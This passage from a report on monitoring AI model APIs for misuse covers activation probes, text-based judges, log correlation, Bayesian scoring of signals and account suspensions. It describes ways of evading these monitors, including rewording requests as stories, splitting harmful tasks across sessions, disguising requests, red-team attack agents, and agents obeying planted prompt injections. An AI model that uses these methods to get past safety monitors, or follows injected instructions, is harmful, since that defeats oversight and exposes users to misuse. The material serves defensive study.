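Anthropic tested its finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

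Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. But the version of the older design that they tested refused only 0.073% of requests, and their cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe therefore made the system use much less compute and made it harder to break, but did not reduce refusals. The 0.05% is not a false-positive rate, because it includes any requests that the system was right to refuse. It also does not measure how much misuse the system missed.

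Google's probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the prompt alone, at one layer in the middle of the model. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. On harmless security questions chosen to look like attacks, the probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the judge. The judge did better on conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns, missing 14% of these attacks while the probe missed 26%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

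### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe for long sessions in which a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. Such a session might contain an hour of ordinary maintenance and one command that wipes someone else's database. The probe reads one layer of Beam and updates a memory of 128 numbers at each token, so its score also depends on earlier parts of the conversation. Linking separate requests requires a different kind of memory. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

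The training data came from 52,387 sessions. About half were deployment data, a third were synthetic, and the rest came from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. In the synthetic sessions, an AI agent received a goal and tried to get a target model to carry it out, rewinding the conversation when an approach failed or altering what the target's tools returned.

A language model then divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and worked through a chart of policy questions for each chunk. If an answer was unclear, it moved to narrower questions or followed both branches. It labelled a chunk only when every branch it followed led to the same verdict. This produced just over a million labelled chunks.

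For comparison, the researchers used three general-purpose models as text monitors. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught the most harmful chunks of the three. It received the policy and scored each finished chunk once, with the earlier conversation as context. The researchers set thresholds for both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, and then measured them on new data:

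| Share flagged at the 5% setting | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Single harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's large lead over Kimi K3 is in finding the harmful part of a session. Kimi K3 does nearly as well at identifying which sessions to review, but the 20-point gap matters much more if the provider wants to stop an agent before it runs a destructive command. Of the 2,828 test sessions that contained harm, the probe first raised a flag after the first harmful chunk in 795 and missed 168 entirely. Its first flag fell in the first harmful chunk in 1,586 sessions and earlier in 279.

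The probe also flagged more harmless chunks. Most of these false alarms came from sessions that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, compared with 0.8% in sessions with no harm. Many of the supposed false alarms that the researchers read appeared to be harmful, so labeling errors probably make the probe look somewhat worse than it is.

Part of the probe's advantage over Kimi K3 may also reflect agreement with the labelling model rather than better recognition of harm. The same procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probe was trained on a million examples of how that procedure applies the policy, while Kimi K3 had only the policy in its prompt. A guard model trained on the same chunks would have been a fairer comparison.

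The test sessions differ from ordinary API traffic in other ways. Almost half contain harm, far more than a provider would see, so the results do not show what share of real alerts would be correct. Half are longer than about 19,000 tokens. The harm is always cyber misuse, so the study provides no evidence about fraud or weapons. Harm was also easier to detect in the synthetic sessions. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 92% of the harmful synthetic sessions but only 73% of the harmful sessions in the deployment data.

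Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an AI agent that Gray Swan built to break safeguards. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam and succeeded in 1,282. The probe flagged all but 87 of the successes, which reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. It raised most of these flags before Beam began its answer. However, Shade had never received feedback from the probe, whereas a real attacker who gets refused can reword the request and try again.

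With 64 people using Beam at once, running the probe on a separate graphics processor (GPU) reduced the model's total output by only 0.6%. But this added a fifth GPU to the four that ran Beam, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe instead shared one of Beam's four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Either arrangement might suit a provider.

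### The openly harmful request

Content monitoring can catch a paying customer who openly asks for ransomware, even if their access record looks normal. A text classifier, a judge or a probe could flag the request before the model starts responding.

A monitor has to cover the kind of misuse the provider wants to catch. The constitution that Cunningham and colleagues used deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so training on it would not teach a classifier to block ransomware. The provider would need another monitor with a policy on hacking.

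Monitors can miss even an open request. The two rows on single requests in the table above come from the closest published test. It used 1,000 harmful requests about techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, and 750 harmless security requests. At the 5% setting, the Iris probe and the three text monitors each missed between 21% and 25% of the harmful requests. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% but flagged only 0.13%. For isolated requests like this customer's, the text monitors did better overall when false alarms had to stay rare.

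These requests showed fewer signs of harm than our customer's request for ransomware, which mentions a victim, so a monitor would probably do better at detecting our customer. The customer would also need to send follow-up messages to get a working program, and each one gives the monitor another chance to detect the misuse.

If the model refuses a harmful request, a monitor that reads only answers would miss the attempt, even though the customer could rephrase the request later or take it to another company. The Iris probe uses separate thresholds for requests and for the model's help, so a provider can log the attempt and still deliver the refusal. If the model complies, a monitor on the answer can stop the program partway through.

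After the flag, the provider still has to check in its account records whether the customer is approved for security work, because a classifier can't detect that approval from the prompt unless the provider adds it.

### Requests that monitors misjudge

Attackers can reword a harmful request until a monitor no longer detects it. Kramár and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack prompts as parts of stories, and used an automatic check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. Their chosen probe missed 42% of the rewritten prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A large model is trained on far more kinds of writing than a probe, which probably explains much of the difference. A cascade can therefore fail on new wording, because a story that the probe gives a very low score is never passed to the large model.

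Disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of hiding a request and its answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A fraudster who needs a passable email may not mind the loss, but someone following instructions for a dangerous chemical might. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

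More varied training data helps with unfamiliar requests. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on synthetic sessions, it scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor sessions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. When they trained it on a similar number of chunks from all sources, it scored 0.84.

Other languages pose a similar problem. A small classifier trained mostly on English may not recognise a request in Khmer, while a judge's performance depends roughly on how well its underlying model understands the language. A probe might have an advantage because the monitored model has already interpreted the sentence. If that model represents a request for ransomware in much the same way in Khmer and English, a probe trained on English could work for both. A provider would have to test this for each language, including how often the probe flags harmless text. Alfano and colleagues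 report no results by language, so their 93.1% may not hold for Portuguese, for example.

Dual-use requests would be hard to classify even if the monitor interpreted every word correctly. In one of Alfano and colleagues' synthetic sessions, a user presents the job as shutting down an old billing system and tells the agent to overwrite a database so that it can't be recovered. The Iris probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 scored it 55 out of 100, below its threshold of 63. The example is labeled harmful, but a company closing a real billing system might use nearly the same words, and the text does not prove who owns the database.

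Weapons monitors also flag harmless scientific requests. Used alone, Anthropic's probe flagged more of them than the company's text classifiers did, which is another reason to have a second monitor check the probe's alerts.

Most customers cannot run a probe. A bank that uses a closed model through an API can run a guard model on the text it sends and receives, but only the company running the model can read the activations. A probe works only with the model it was built for, so the provider has to train a new one when it replaces the model. To search last month's traffic with a new probe, the provider must have saved either the activations or the text, so that it can run the text through the model again.

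Open-weight models give outsiders more access. Reflection AI released Beam's weights in October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Anyone with enough hardware can now run Beam and read its activations, and Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding the probe to two common programs for serving models. A company that offers Beam to its staff could use the probe to watch for misuse, but a criminal who runs Beam on private machines can leave it out.

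## How platform and model signals are joined

The Dublin software firm whose key leaked had 9,000 unexplained requests from Brazil in its access log, which a contractor running a weekend test could have made. The provider's text classifier might also flag 30 of the firm's requests that day because they ask for copies of a bank's login page. A web designer working for a real bank could have sent those. But if all 30 came from Brazil, an innocent explanation has to account for both their origin and their content, and few contractors would need copies of a bank's login page to test the firm's software.

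Investigators join platform and model signals through correlation, which means linking events from different logs, times or accounts to one actor and judging them together. They put the events in a common format, link those that seem to come from the same actor, choose a time window, score each linked group, and send the highest-scoring groups to reviewers.

### Finding the events that belong together

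Different logs often use different names for the same thing. *Unified Security Intelligence* (singhabhi, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, includes queries for joining a customer's logs on Azure. In these queries, the network address is "source_ip" in the application's log, "IPAddress" in the sign-in log, "CallerIPAddress" in the model service's log and "RemoteIP" in security alerts. An analyst has to specify that all four fields hold addresses before the software can compare them.

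Shared standards can save some of this work. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* (2026) describes the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, an open format for security logs. The format's March 2026 version added fields for AI models, including token counts and the role of each participant in an exchange. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, also covers model calls, but its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had "Development" status in April 2026.

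Without a standard way to label a conversation's identifier, a small change can stop tools from linking the conversation's calls. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from developers of the website software Drupal, describes tools that find the identifier by looking for certain prefixes in the conversation's tags. One update introduced a new prefix that none of the existing tools could read. The identifier was in the log, but a dashboard could no longer use it to group the calls.

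The request identifier is the most reliable link between platform and model signals because it connects records of the same call. An API key links every call that uses it, though several people may hold the key. A session identifier links the turns of one conversation. Addresses and payment cards can link separate accounts, such as two accounts held by a customer who is planning to break into a company's network.

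A hash of the prompt, which is a short code computed from its text, can also link accounts. Identical prompts produce identical hashes, so a company can find copies without keeping the text. The guide proposes an alert when at least five users send the same prompt within an hour. A chatbot with a clickable "Where is my order?" button would trigger this alert repeatedly, because each click sends the same prompt. A fraudster could also avoid the alert by changing a comma in each copy, since any change to the text produces a different hash.

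A longer time window joins more signals by coincidence. Suppose an employee mistypes a password and triggers a false content flag about once a week each. If the two are unrelated, the chance that a mistyped password occurred in the hour before a given flag is about 0.6%. It rises to 13% for a day and 63% for a week. A short window excludes most of these coincidences, but it also fails to join the steps of a slow plan.

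The right time window also depends on the link. A payment card may identify the same customer for years, but internet providers reassign IP addresses, so two accounts that used one address a month apart may belong to different people. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025), a study from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, analysed addresses over 24-hour periods partly to limit errors from reassignment.

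### Joining Azure's logs

The Azure guide uses a customer-support chatbot as its example. For each request, the chatbot's log records the time, request and session identifiers, user, address, model, prompt hash, and whether the request passed a security check. The guide compares this log with four other sources:

| Compared with | Linked by | Period | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sign-ins | User | 1 hour | High |
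| Addresses the user normally signs in from | User, then address | Last hour against the previous 7 days | Medium |
| Alerts from Defender, Microsoft's security service | Application | 1 hour | Critical |
| Known malicious addresses | Address | 10 minutes | High |

The guide also includes a query that searches the model service's log for addresses that make at least 50 requests in an hour. It recommends joining that log to the others, but none of its published queries do so.

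The query for failed sign-ins shows how easily a join can fail. It looks for chatbot users who failed a security check and also had a failed sign-in, which the guide treats as evidence of a stolen account. It matches them by comparing the chatbot's user identifier with the user's login name. But the sample identifier, "user_550e8400", is not a login name, and neither is the Entra object ID that Microsoft tells developers to put in this field. With either value, the query would find no matches and report no error, so a security team could wrongly conclude that no accounts showed this pattern.

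Even with matching identifiers, the query wouldn't establish that anyone had broken in, because it keeps only failed sign-ins. It also doesn't compare the addresses used for those sign-ins with the chatbot user's address, so it might link a stranger's attempts to guess an employee's password with a false content flag that the employee triggered.

The Defender query, by contrast, can match too much. It matches only on the application's name, although the guide says it finds cases where the application and Defender flag the same user. According to singhabhi, 1–3% of checks typically fail, so a chatbot that gets 10,000 requests an hour might have 200 failures in that hour. A single Defender alert about the chatbot would match all 200 and give the security team 200 critical findings, most of them about people unconnected to the alert. Another query in the guide, which measures how quickly alerts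 arrive, matches on application, user and address together. Doing the same here would remove most of the false links.

### Deciding what to record

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much longer list of records. It covers 14 kinds of threat and lists "monitoring artifacts" for each, meaning records that might reveal it. Several of them become more useful when a company combines evidence about access with evidence about content:

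| Possible misuse | Evidence in the exchange | Evidence about access |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a refusal | Many rewordings of a refused prompt, or a sudden change in what the user wants | The same user or session made the attempts |
| Copying a model by training another on its answers | Successive prompts that differ by one or two tokens, and answers with little variety | Bursts of requests from one customer |
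| Abusing a tool | An unusual instruction, such as a payment far above the normal amount | A user with few permissions started an action that requires many |

In one example, a user asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly for a security test. The assistant refuses several times, and the user gradually steers it towards writing one. Any single version of the request might get a low score, but a log that groups the refused prompts by user and similarity would show that the user kept trying.

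Zhang and colleagues also want companies to produce a report for each incident that reconstructs the order of events and traces them to a cause. They argue for a framework but don't test it, so they give no recall or false-positive rates for these artifacts. A company would have to measure how often each one appears in its own harmless traffic.

### Why most single flags are wrong

Suppose a hypothetical provider handles 10 million cases a month, 100 of which are misuse. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 90 misuse cases and about 100,000 harmless ones. About 0.09% of the flags are correct, or roughly one in 1,100.

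Security researchers had already encountered this problem in intrusion detection. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so about one record in 50,000 is evidence of an intrusion. If a detector caught all of those records and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

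People stop trusting alarms long before that point. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Reviewers at the invented provider would open more than a thousand harmless cases for each real one and might well dismiss the real one out of habit.

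If the provider counts each linked group as a case, it has to measure its false-positive rate on groups too, because a group has more chances than a single request to trigger a false flag.

### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to update the chance of misuse after each new signal. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of misuse cases with the number of harmless ones:

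odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | misuse) / P(signal | harmless)

P(signal | misuse) is the share of misuse cases with the signal, and P(signal | harmless) is the share of harmless cases with it. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the signal points to misuse. A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in both groups, so it does not help distinguish misuse from harmless use.

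For the invented provider, the prior odds of misuse are about 1 to 100,000. The monitor flags 90% of misuse and 1% of harmless cases, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 90 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.09%, as before.

Suppose half of the misuse cases also involve a country that the account has never used before, compared with 1% of the harmless cases. That signal has a ratio of 50. Volume far above normal appears in 40% of misuse cases and 2% of harmless ones, for a ratio of 20. If the signals are independent within each group, the numbers fall like this:

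| Cases with | Misuse | Harmless | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal considered yet | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Content flag | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Content flag and new country | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| Content flag, new country and high volume | 18 | 20 | 47% |

A reviewer could read the remaining 38 cases in a day and expect nearly half of them to be misuse. But requiring all three signals has filtered out 82 of the 100 misuse cases. A provider can keep more of them by scoring every case instead. For instance, a flagged case with high volume but a familiar country has about a 0.9% chance of being misuse, ten times the chance for the content flag alone.

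The absence of a signal lowers the score. The business that cheats its clients while using ordinary access and polite prompts would show none of the three signals, so with these numbers the provider would rate its activity about 30 times less likely to be misuse than an average case.

### Signals with a shared cause

The 47% figure assumes that harmless customers who appear in a new country are no more likely than other harmless customers to have high volume. In practice, one event often causes both. For example, a new customer might test its software in one country and then launch it in another, so its calls start coming from a new country and their volume jumps on the same day.

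Suppose half of the harmless cases with a new country also have high volume, because many of them are launches like this. Then 500 of the 1,000 harmless cases in the third row of the table remain after the last step, instead of 20. If 18 misuse cases still remain, the chance of misuse is 18 in 518, or 3.5%, which is lower than the 4.3% before volume was considered. Among customers in a new country, high volume is now weak evidence against misuse, because it is slightly more common in harmless cases (50%) than in misuse (40%).

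The correct calculation uses the ratio for volume among cases that already have the other signals, which here is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, instead of 20. Multiplying the original ratios for country and volume counts the launch as two separate pieces of evidence and gives 1,000, which is 25 times the true combined ratio of 40.

Model-level signals can share causes too. The Azure guide rates confidence as very high when both the application and Defender flag a user, but the same prompt may have triggered both flags. If a novelist's murder scene wrongly triggers one content filter, it may well trigger the other. An engineer's automated test can produce both the bursts of requests and the nearly identical prompts that Zhang and colleagues associate with copying a model.

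Shared causes can also make multiplication understate the evidence. If many thieves use the same program, which always routes calls through one country and sends them at full speed, the two signals will occur together more often in misuse than their separate rates imply. To measure this effect, a provider needs enough confirmed cases to count how often the signals occur together. The invented provider has only 18 misuse cases with all three signals, so its estimate would be rough. A cautious alternative is to group signals that probably share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

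### Linking the wrong people

A score that is correct for a group can be unfair to individuals in it if the group contains more than one actor. Shared IP addresses cause many of these errors. Mobile networks and other internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because IPv4 addresses have run short. This practice is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, and customers usually don't know about it.

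Giotsas and Fayed found that websites using Cloudflare limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet on average, 7% of requests from a shared address looked automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Many of the people affected were probably ordinary users whose combined traffic looked excessive.

The same thing could happen to accounts on an AI service. Suppose 400 harmless accounts share an address, and each has a 1% chance of a false content flag in a given week. The group will average four flags that week. A rule that suspends all linked accounts after three flags in a week would have about a 76% chance of suspending all 400.

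A provider can reduce these errors by estimating how many people share an address. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to identify addresses that internet companies share among customers, and to distinguish them from VPNs, proxies and addresses with a single subscriber. It relies heavily on variety, since a thousand people use more kinds of device and visit more unrelated sites than one person running a program. The classifier was right 98% of the time on test data. Its errors were mainly VPN and proxy addresses misclassified as shared ones.

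Even an address with few users is weak evidence that two accounts belong to one person. Suppose a banned user has one other account among a million, with a 30% chance that it uses the same address. If each stranger's account has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching, about ten strangers will match, and a matching account has only about a 3% chance of belonging to the banned user. A shared payment card would make the link much stronger. But a married couple might share both the address and the card, so the two matches could again have a shared cause.

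Errors spread when software chains links together. If Ana shares an office IP address with Ben, and Ben shares a payment card with Carla, simple linking software puts all three in one group, even though Ana may never have heard of Carla. VPNs make this worse because one VPN address can connect dozens of unrelated groups. The provider can limit the spread by ignoring addresses with many users or by requiring two kinds of link before it merges accounts.

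Proxy resellers send their customers' requests through a pool of accounts. One account may carry requests from hundreds of customers, and one customer's requests may go through many accounts. If the provider treats each account as one person, it blames some customers for what others did and misses customers whose misuse is spread across accounts.

Legitimate intermediaries can create the same confusion. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many AI providers, lets a customer attach an identifier for each end user. Requests without one share a single identity for the customer's account, so a provider that blocks one person may block everyone else on that account. OpenAI lets customers send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. This distinguishes visitors from one another, but a visitor who returns in a new session looks like a new user.

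### Missing, late and sampled records

Monitoring can miss a call that lacks a field. Microsoft applies the data security policies in its compliance product only to Azure AI calls that include user information. Other calls still appear in the audit records. A query that counts incidents by user may also drop every call with an empty user field, and the stolen key in Dublin would then be missing from the results.

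Records can also go missing on the way to the monitor. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the number of events an application sends with the number the monitoring system receives. A difference might come from a crash, a full disk or deliberate tampering. An investigator who knows 5% of records are missing can at least avoid treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

Mismatched clocks cause smaller but awkward errors. Suppose a firm checks whether its program retrieved a key from the digital vault in the two minutes before each call. If the vault's clock runs three minutes fast, each retrieval appears to come after the call, and every legitimate call looks as if it used a stolen key. Some records also arrive late, so a query that runs every ten minutes and examines only the last ten can miss them permanently. Overlapping the query windows fixes this, but the software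 then has to remove duplicates.

Companies with heavy traffic sometimes keep only a sample of their logs. Giotsas and Fayed used a 1% sample, which still gave them a good picture of addresses with thousands of users. A sample that small would work badly for finding one person, because someone who makes 50 requests has about a 60% chance of leaving no record in it. If two logs each keep a separate random 1% of requests, only about 1 request in 10,000 will appear in both, so very few records can be joined.

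### Fixed rules and learned scores

Fixed rules are easy to explain. If a rule flags any address with at least 50 requests in an hour, an engineer can test it and a customer can check the count. But an attacker who learns the limit can stop at 49. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest watching for users who repeatedly come close to a quota without exceeding it.

A rule's query can also differ from its description. The Azure guide describes a rule that detects three attempts within ten minutes to override a model's instructions, but the query counts attempts from one IP address over a whole day. If a thousand people share that address, three unrelated users making one attempt each could trigger the rule.

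Learned baselines adjust to each user. Sentinel, Microsoft's tool for analysing security logs, can learn that one user normally makes ten requests a day and flag a jump to 500 in an hour. It can also avoid flagging a user who always makes 60 an hour, whom the fixed rule would flag every time. But a new customer has no history, and Axelsson points out that attackers can train such a system to accept their behaviour as normal. A thief might do this by slowly increasing the number of requests over a month.

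In the tests Axelsson reviewed, every detector of unusual behaviour had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high for the hypothetical network. Some detectors of known attack patterns came close to the required rate, but their recall fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. These results are more than 25 years old, but they are consistent with the guide's advice to start with content violations and request limits and add behavioural rules once there is a baseline. The guide claims very low false-positive rates for content violations and request limits but gives no figures.

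A model trained on confirmed cases can also learn that a new country and high volume together have a combined ratio of 40 instead of 1,000, without anyone identifying product launches as the reason. But its training labels usually come from cases that reviewers have examined. Misuse that nobody flagged is labeled harmless in the training data, so the model may miss similar cases.

Learned systems, like any detector that changes over time, are also harder to explain to the people they flag. When Microsoft (2026) replaced an older alert about former employees' accounts with a "dynamic detection model" maintained by its security experts, it warned customers that the alert's behaviour might change. The same activity could trigger an alert in June but not in September. To handle an appeal fairly, the company would need to keep the model version and the signals that produced the original score.

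### From a score to a suspension

Microsoft offers a risk score that combines signals from all of a person's related accounts, sessions and applications and can automatically trigger access restrictions. These restrictions can stop a thief within minutes, but they can also lock out a customer before anyone has looked at the case if the linked accounts belong to different people or the signals share an innocent cause.

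In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Its notice, which NDTV quoted, cited "a high volume of signals" from automated systems and stated that a review had followed. It did not identify the terms that Belo had allegedly broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), staff lost their usual workflows and conversation histories, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classes the suspension as an AI incident because it disrupted the business.

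A large number of signals is weaker evidence of misuse if the signals repeat the same mistake. For example, sixty colleagues who use the same template could set off hundreds of flags with one harmless phrase. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether something like this happened at Belo, but a reviewer can check for it by counting the different prompts and the different reasons that produced the flags.

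The provider also has to decide how probable misuse must be before it suspends a customer. Suspension makes sense when the odds of misuse exceed the harm from suspending an innocent customer divided by the harm from letting a misuser continue. If a wrong suspension does four times as much harm as a missed case of misuse, the odds must be above 4 to 1, or a probability above 80%. The case with all three signals and a 47% chance of misuse would deserve a prompt review but not an automatic suspension. For a suspected biological weapon, where letting the user continue could do far more harm, the provider might act on a much lower probability.

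Waiting for more evidence is another option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that responding to every signal wastes money, while ignoring signals makes detection useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Each extra signal makes a wrong suspension less likely, but a real attacker can keep working while the platform waits.

Narrower measures, such as blocking one end user instead of a whole company, do less harm if the provider is wrong. However, OpenAI warns that such a block works only if the customer stops that person from opening another account. In the Dublin case, the provider could disable the exposed key without suspending the firm's account.

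## Misuse spread over many requests

Linking a customer's requests helps only if the provider judges them together. Most monitors described so far score one exchange at a time, so they can pass every part of a task that they would have blocked as a whole.

### Why every part can pass

Suppose five of a provider's customers are working on the same harmful task, which has four parts. Each part also has ordinary uses, and 10,000 honest customers ask for it in a typical month. A monitor that reads one of these requests has no good reason to block it, because the chance that it came from one of the five is 5 in 10,005, or about 0.05%. The same is true of the other three parts. But few honest customers need all four. If 20 do, perhaps because they manage computer networks, then 5 of the 25 customers who request all four parts are misusers, or 20%.

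The higher figure comes from the combination, so a monitor that judges each request separately would miss it, even if it were more accurate. Tests of how well monitors recognise the parts usually report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC summarises the whole curve, so it can be high even when recall is poor at the very low false-positive rates that a large provider needs.

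Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, split two sets of technical questions into parts. Well-guarded models answer the questions in one set and refuse those in the other. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the parts of one set from those of the other (AUC 0.60), and did better on jailbreak prompts (0.71). Training it on examples of the same attacks, which favours the defender, raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but the parts remained harder to recognise than the jailbreak prompts.

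Splitting a harmful task over many requests can also weaken the models' own refusals. In *Magnet*, a Microsoft study, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same harmful tasks in three ways. On average, the models did at least half of the task in 18.7% of runs when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for some models.

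### What a stateful monitor keeps

A stateful monitor uses information from earlier requests to judge later ones. The most direct way to do this is to reread the full history whenever a message arrives, but the amount of reading then grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in the Oxford study *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In a conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 6,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the conversation at every message reads 93,000. Over months, an account's history may also outgrow what the monitoring model can read at once. The natural choice is to drop the oldest messages, but that would remove the start of a slow plan.

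A monitor can instead keep a running summary, or a selection of the most suspicious passages, and read that alongside each new request. This takes much less compute, but the monitor has to discard information before later requests arrive, and an unremarkable request from March may matter only because of another one in May.

A cumulative score reduces a customer's history to one number. Suppose a customer sends ten requests that are each 1.5 times as common among misusers as among honest customers. If the requests are independent evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 58. But if the customer also sends 200 ordinary requests, each with a ratio of 0.98, the score falls back to about 1, and a busy account looks no more suspicious than average. The score also doesn't measure whether the ten requests fit together.

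Tallies like this suit harms that build up gradually. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, use one for psychological harm. They flag individual answers in which the AI's behaviour is a known risk factor and add up the flags over time.

In clustering, the provider groups similar conversations from all its customers and then examines the groups. This doesn't require knowing who sent what.

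### Within one conversation

A sequential monitor rereads a conversation at each step and judges its parts together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking requests, with the divisions checked by people. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team found that sequential monitors perform well even on cheap models, and that mixing unrelated harmless requests into a conversation makes the harmful task harder to recognise. Chen's team counted a flag as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, no matter how early.

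To measure the timing too, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works for a user and calls tools. Chen's request lists supplied the user's side of 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations. The model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so no real tools ran. Another 582 transcripts mix harmless requests into the harmful tasks, and 1,644 are copies in which the agent refuses partway through.

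The remaining 2,828 transcripts contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as an email. The user in these transcripts may be innocent. The agent obeys the planted instruction in about two-thirds of them, and in the rest it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which runs from the message where the agent first commits to a harmful action to the step where it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early, one at message 30 is in time, and one at message 71 is late. The typical window is 10 messages long for split tasks and 2 for injections.

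AUC ignores all of this because it compares each transcript's highest score, wherever in the transcript that score occurs. If an agent emails a customer database to a stranger and the monitor flags the theft one message later, the transcript still counts as a success, even though it is too late to stop the email.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. They set thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, then measured how many harmful ones each monitor caught and how often its first flag fell inside the window. These are the results for four of them, with Gemma 4 also doing the monitoring:

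| What the monitor read and judged | Split tasks: AUC | Caught | First flag in window | Injections: AUC | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, for the action in it | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Whole conversation, for the aim of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | None: too many false alarms |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
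| Quotations that a first model call picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

The monitor that judged the aim of the tasks was the best of the four at recognising split tasks, but it performed close to chance on injections. The planted instruction appears in every injection transcript, including the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text flags harmful and harmless transcripts alike. This monitor's false-positive rate on injections never fell below 63%. Asking the same model about the agent's latest action solved most of the problem, with almost no loss of performance on split tasks.

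A monitor reading only the agent's latest message did surprisingly well on split tasks, probably in part because of how the researchers made the transcripts. They told Gemma 4 the final goal so that it would understand vague requests, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked, which made the harm visible in a single message. A customer who asks for text or code and does the harmful part elsewhere would leave much less for a monitor to find, so the 0.95 probably overstates how well these monitors work.

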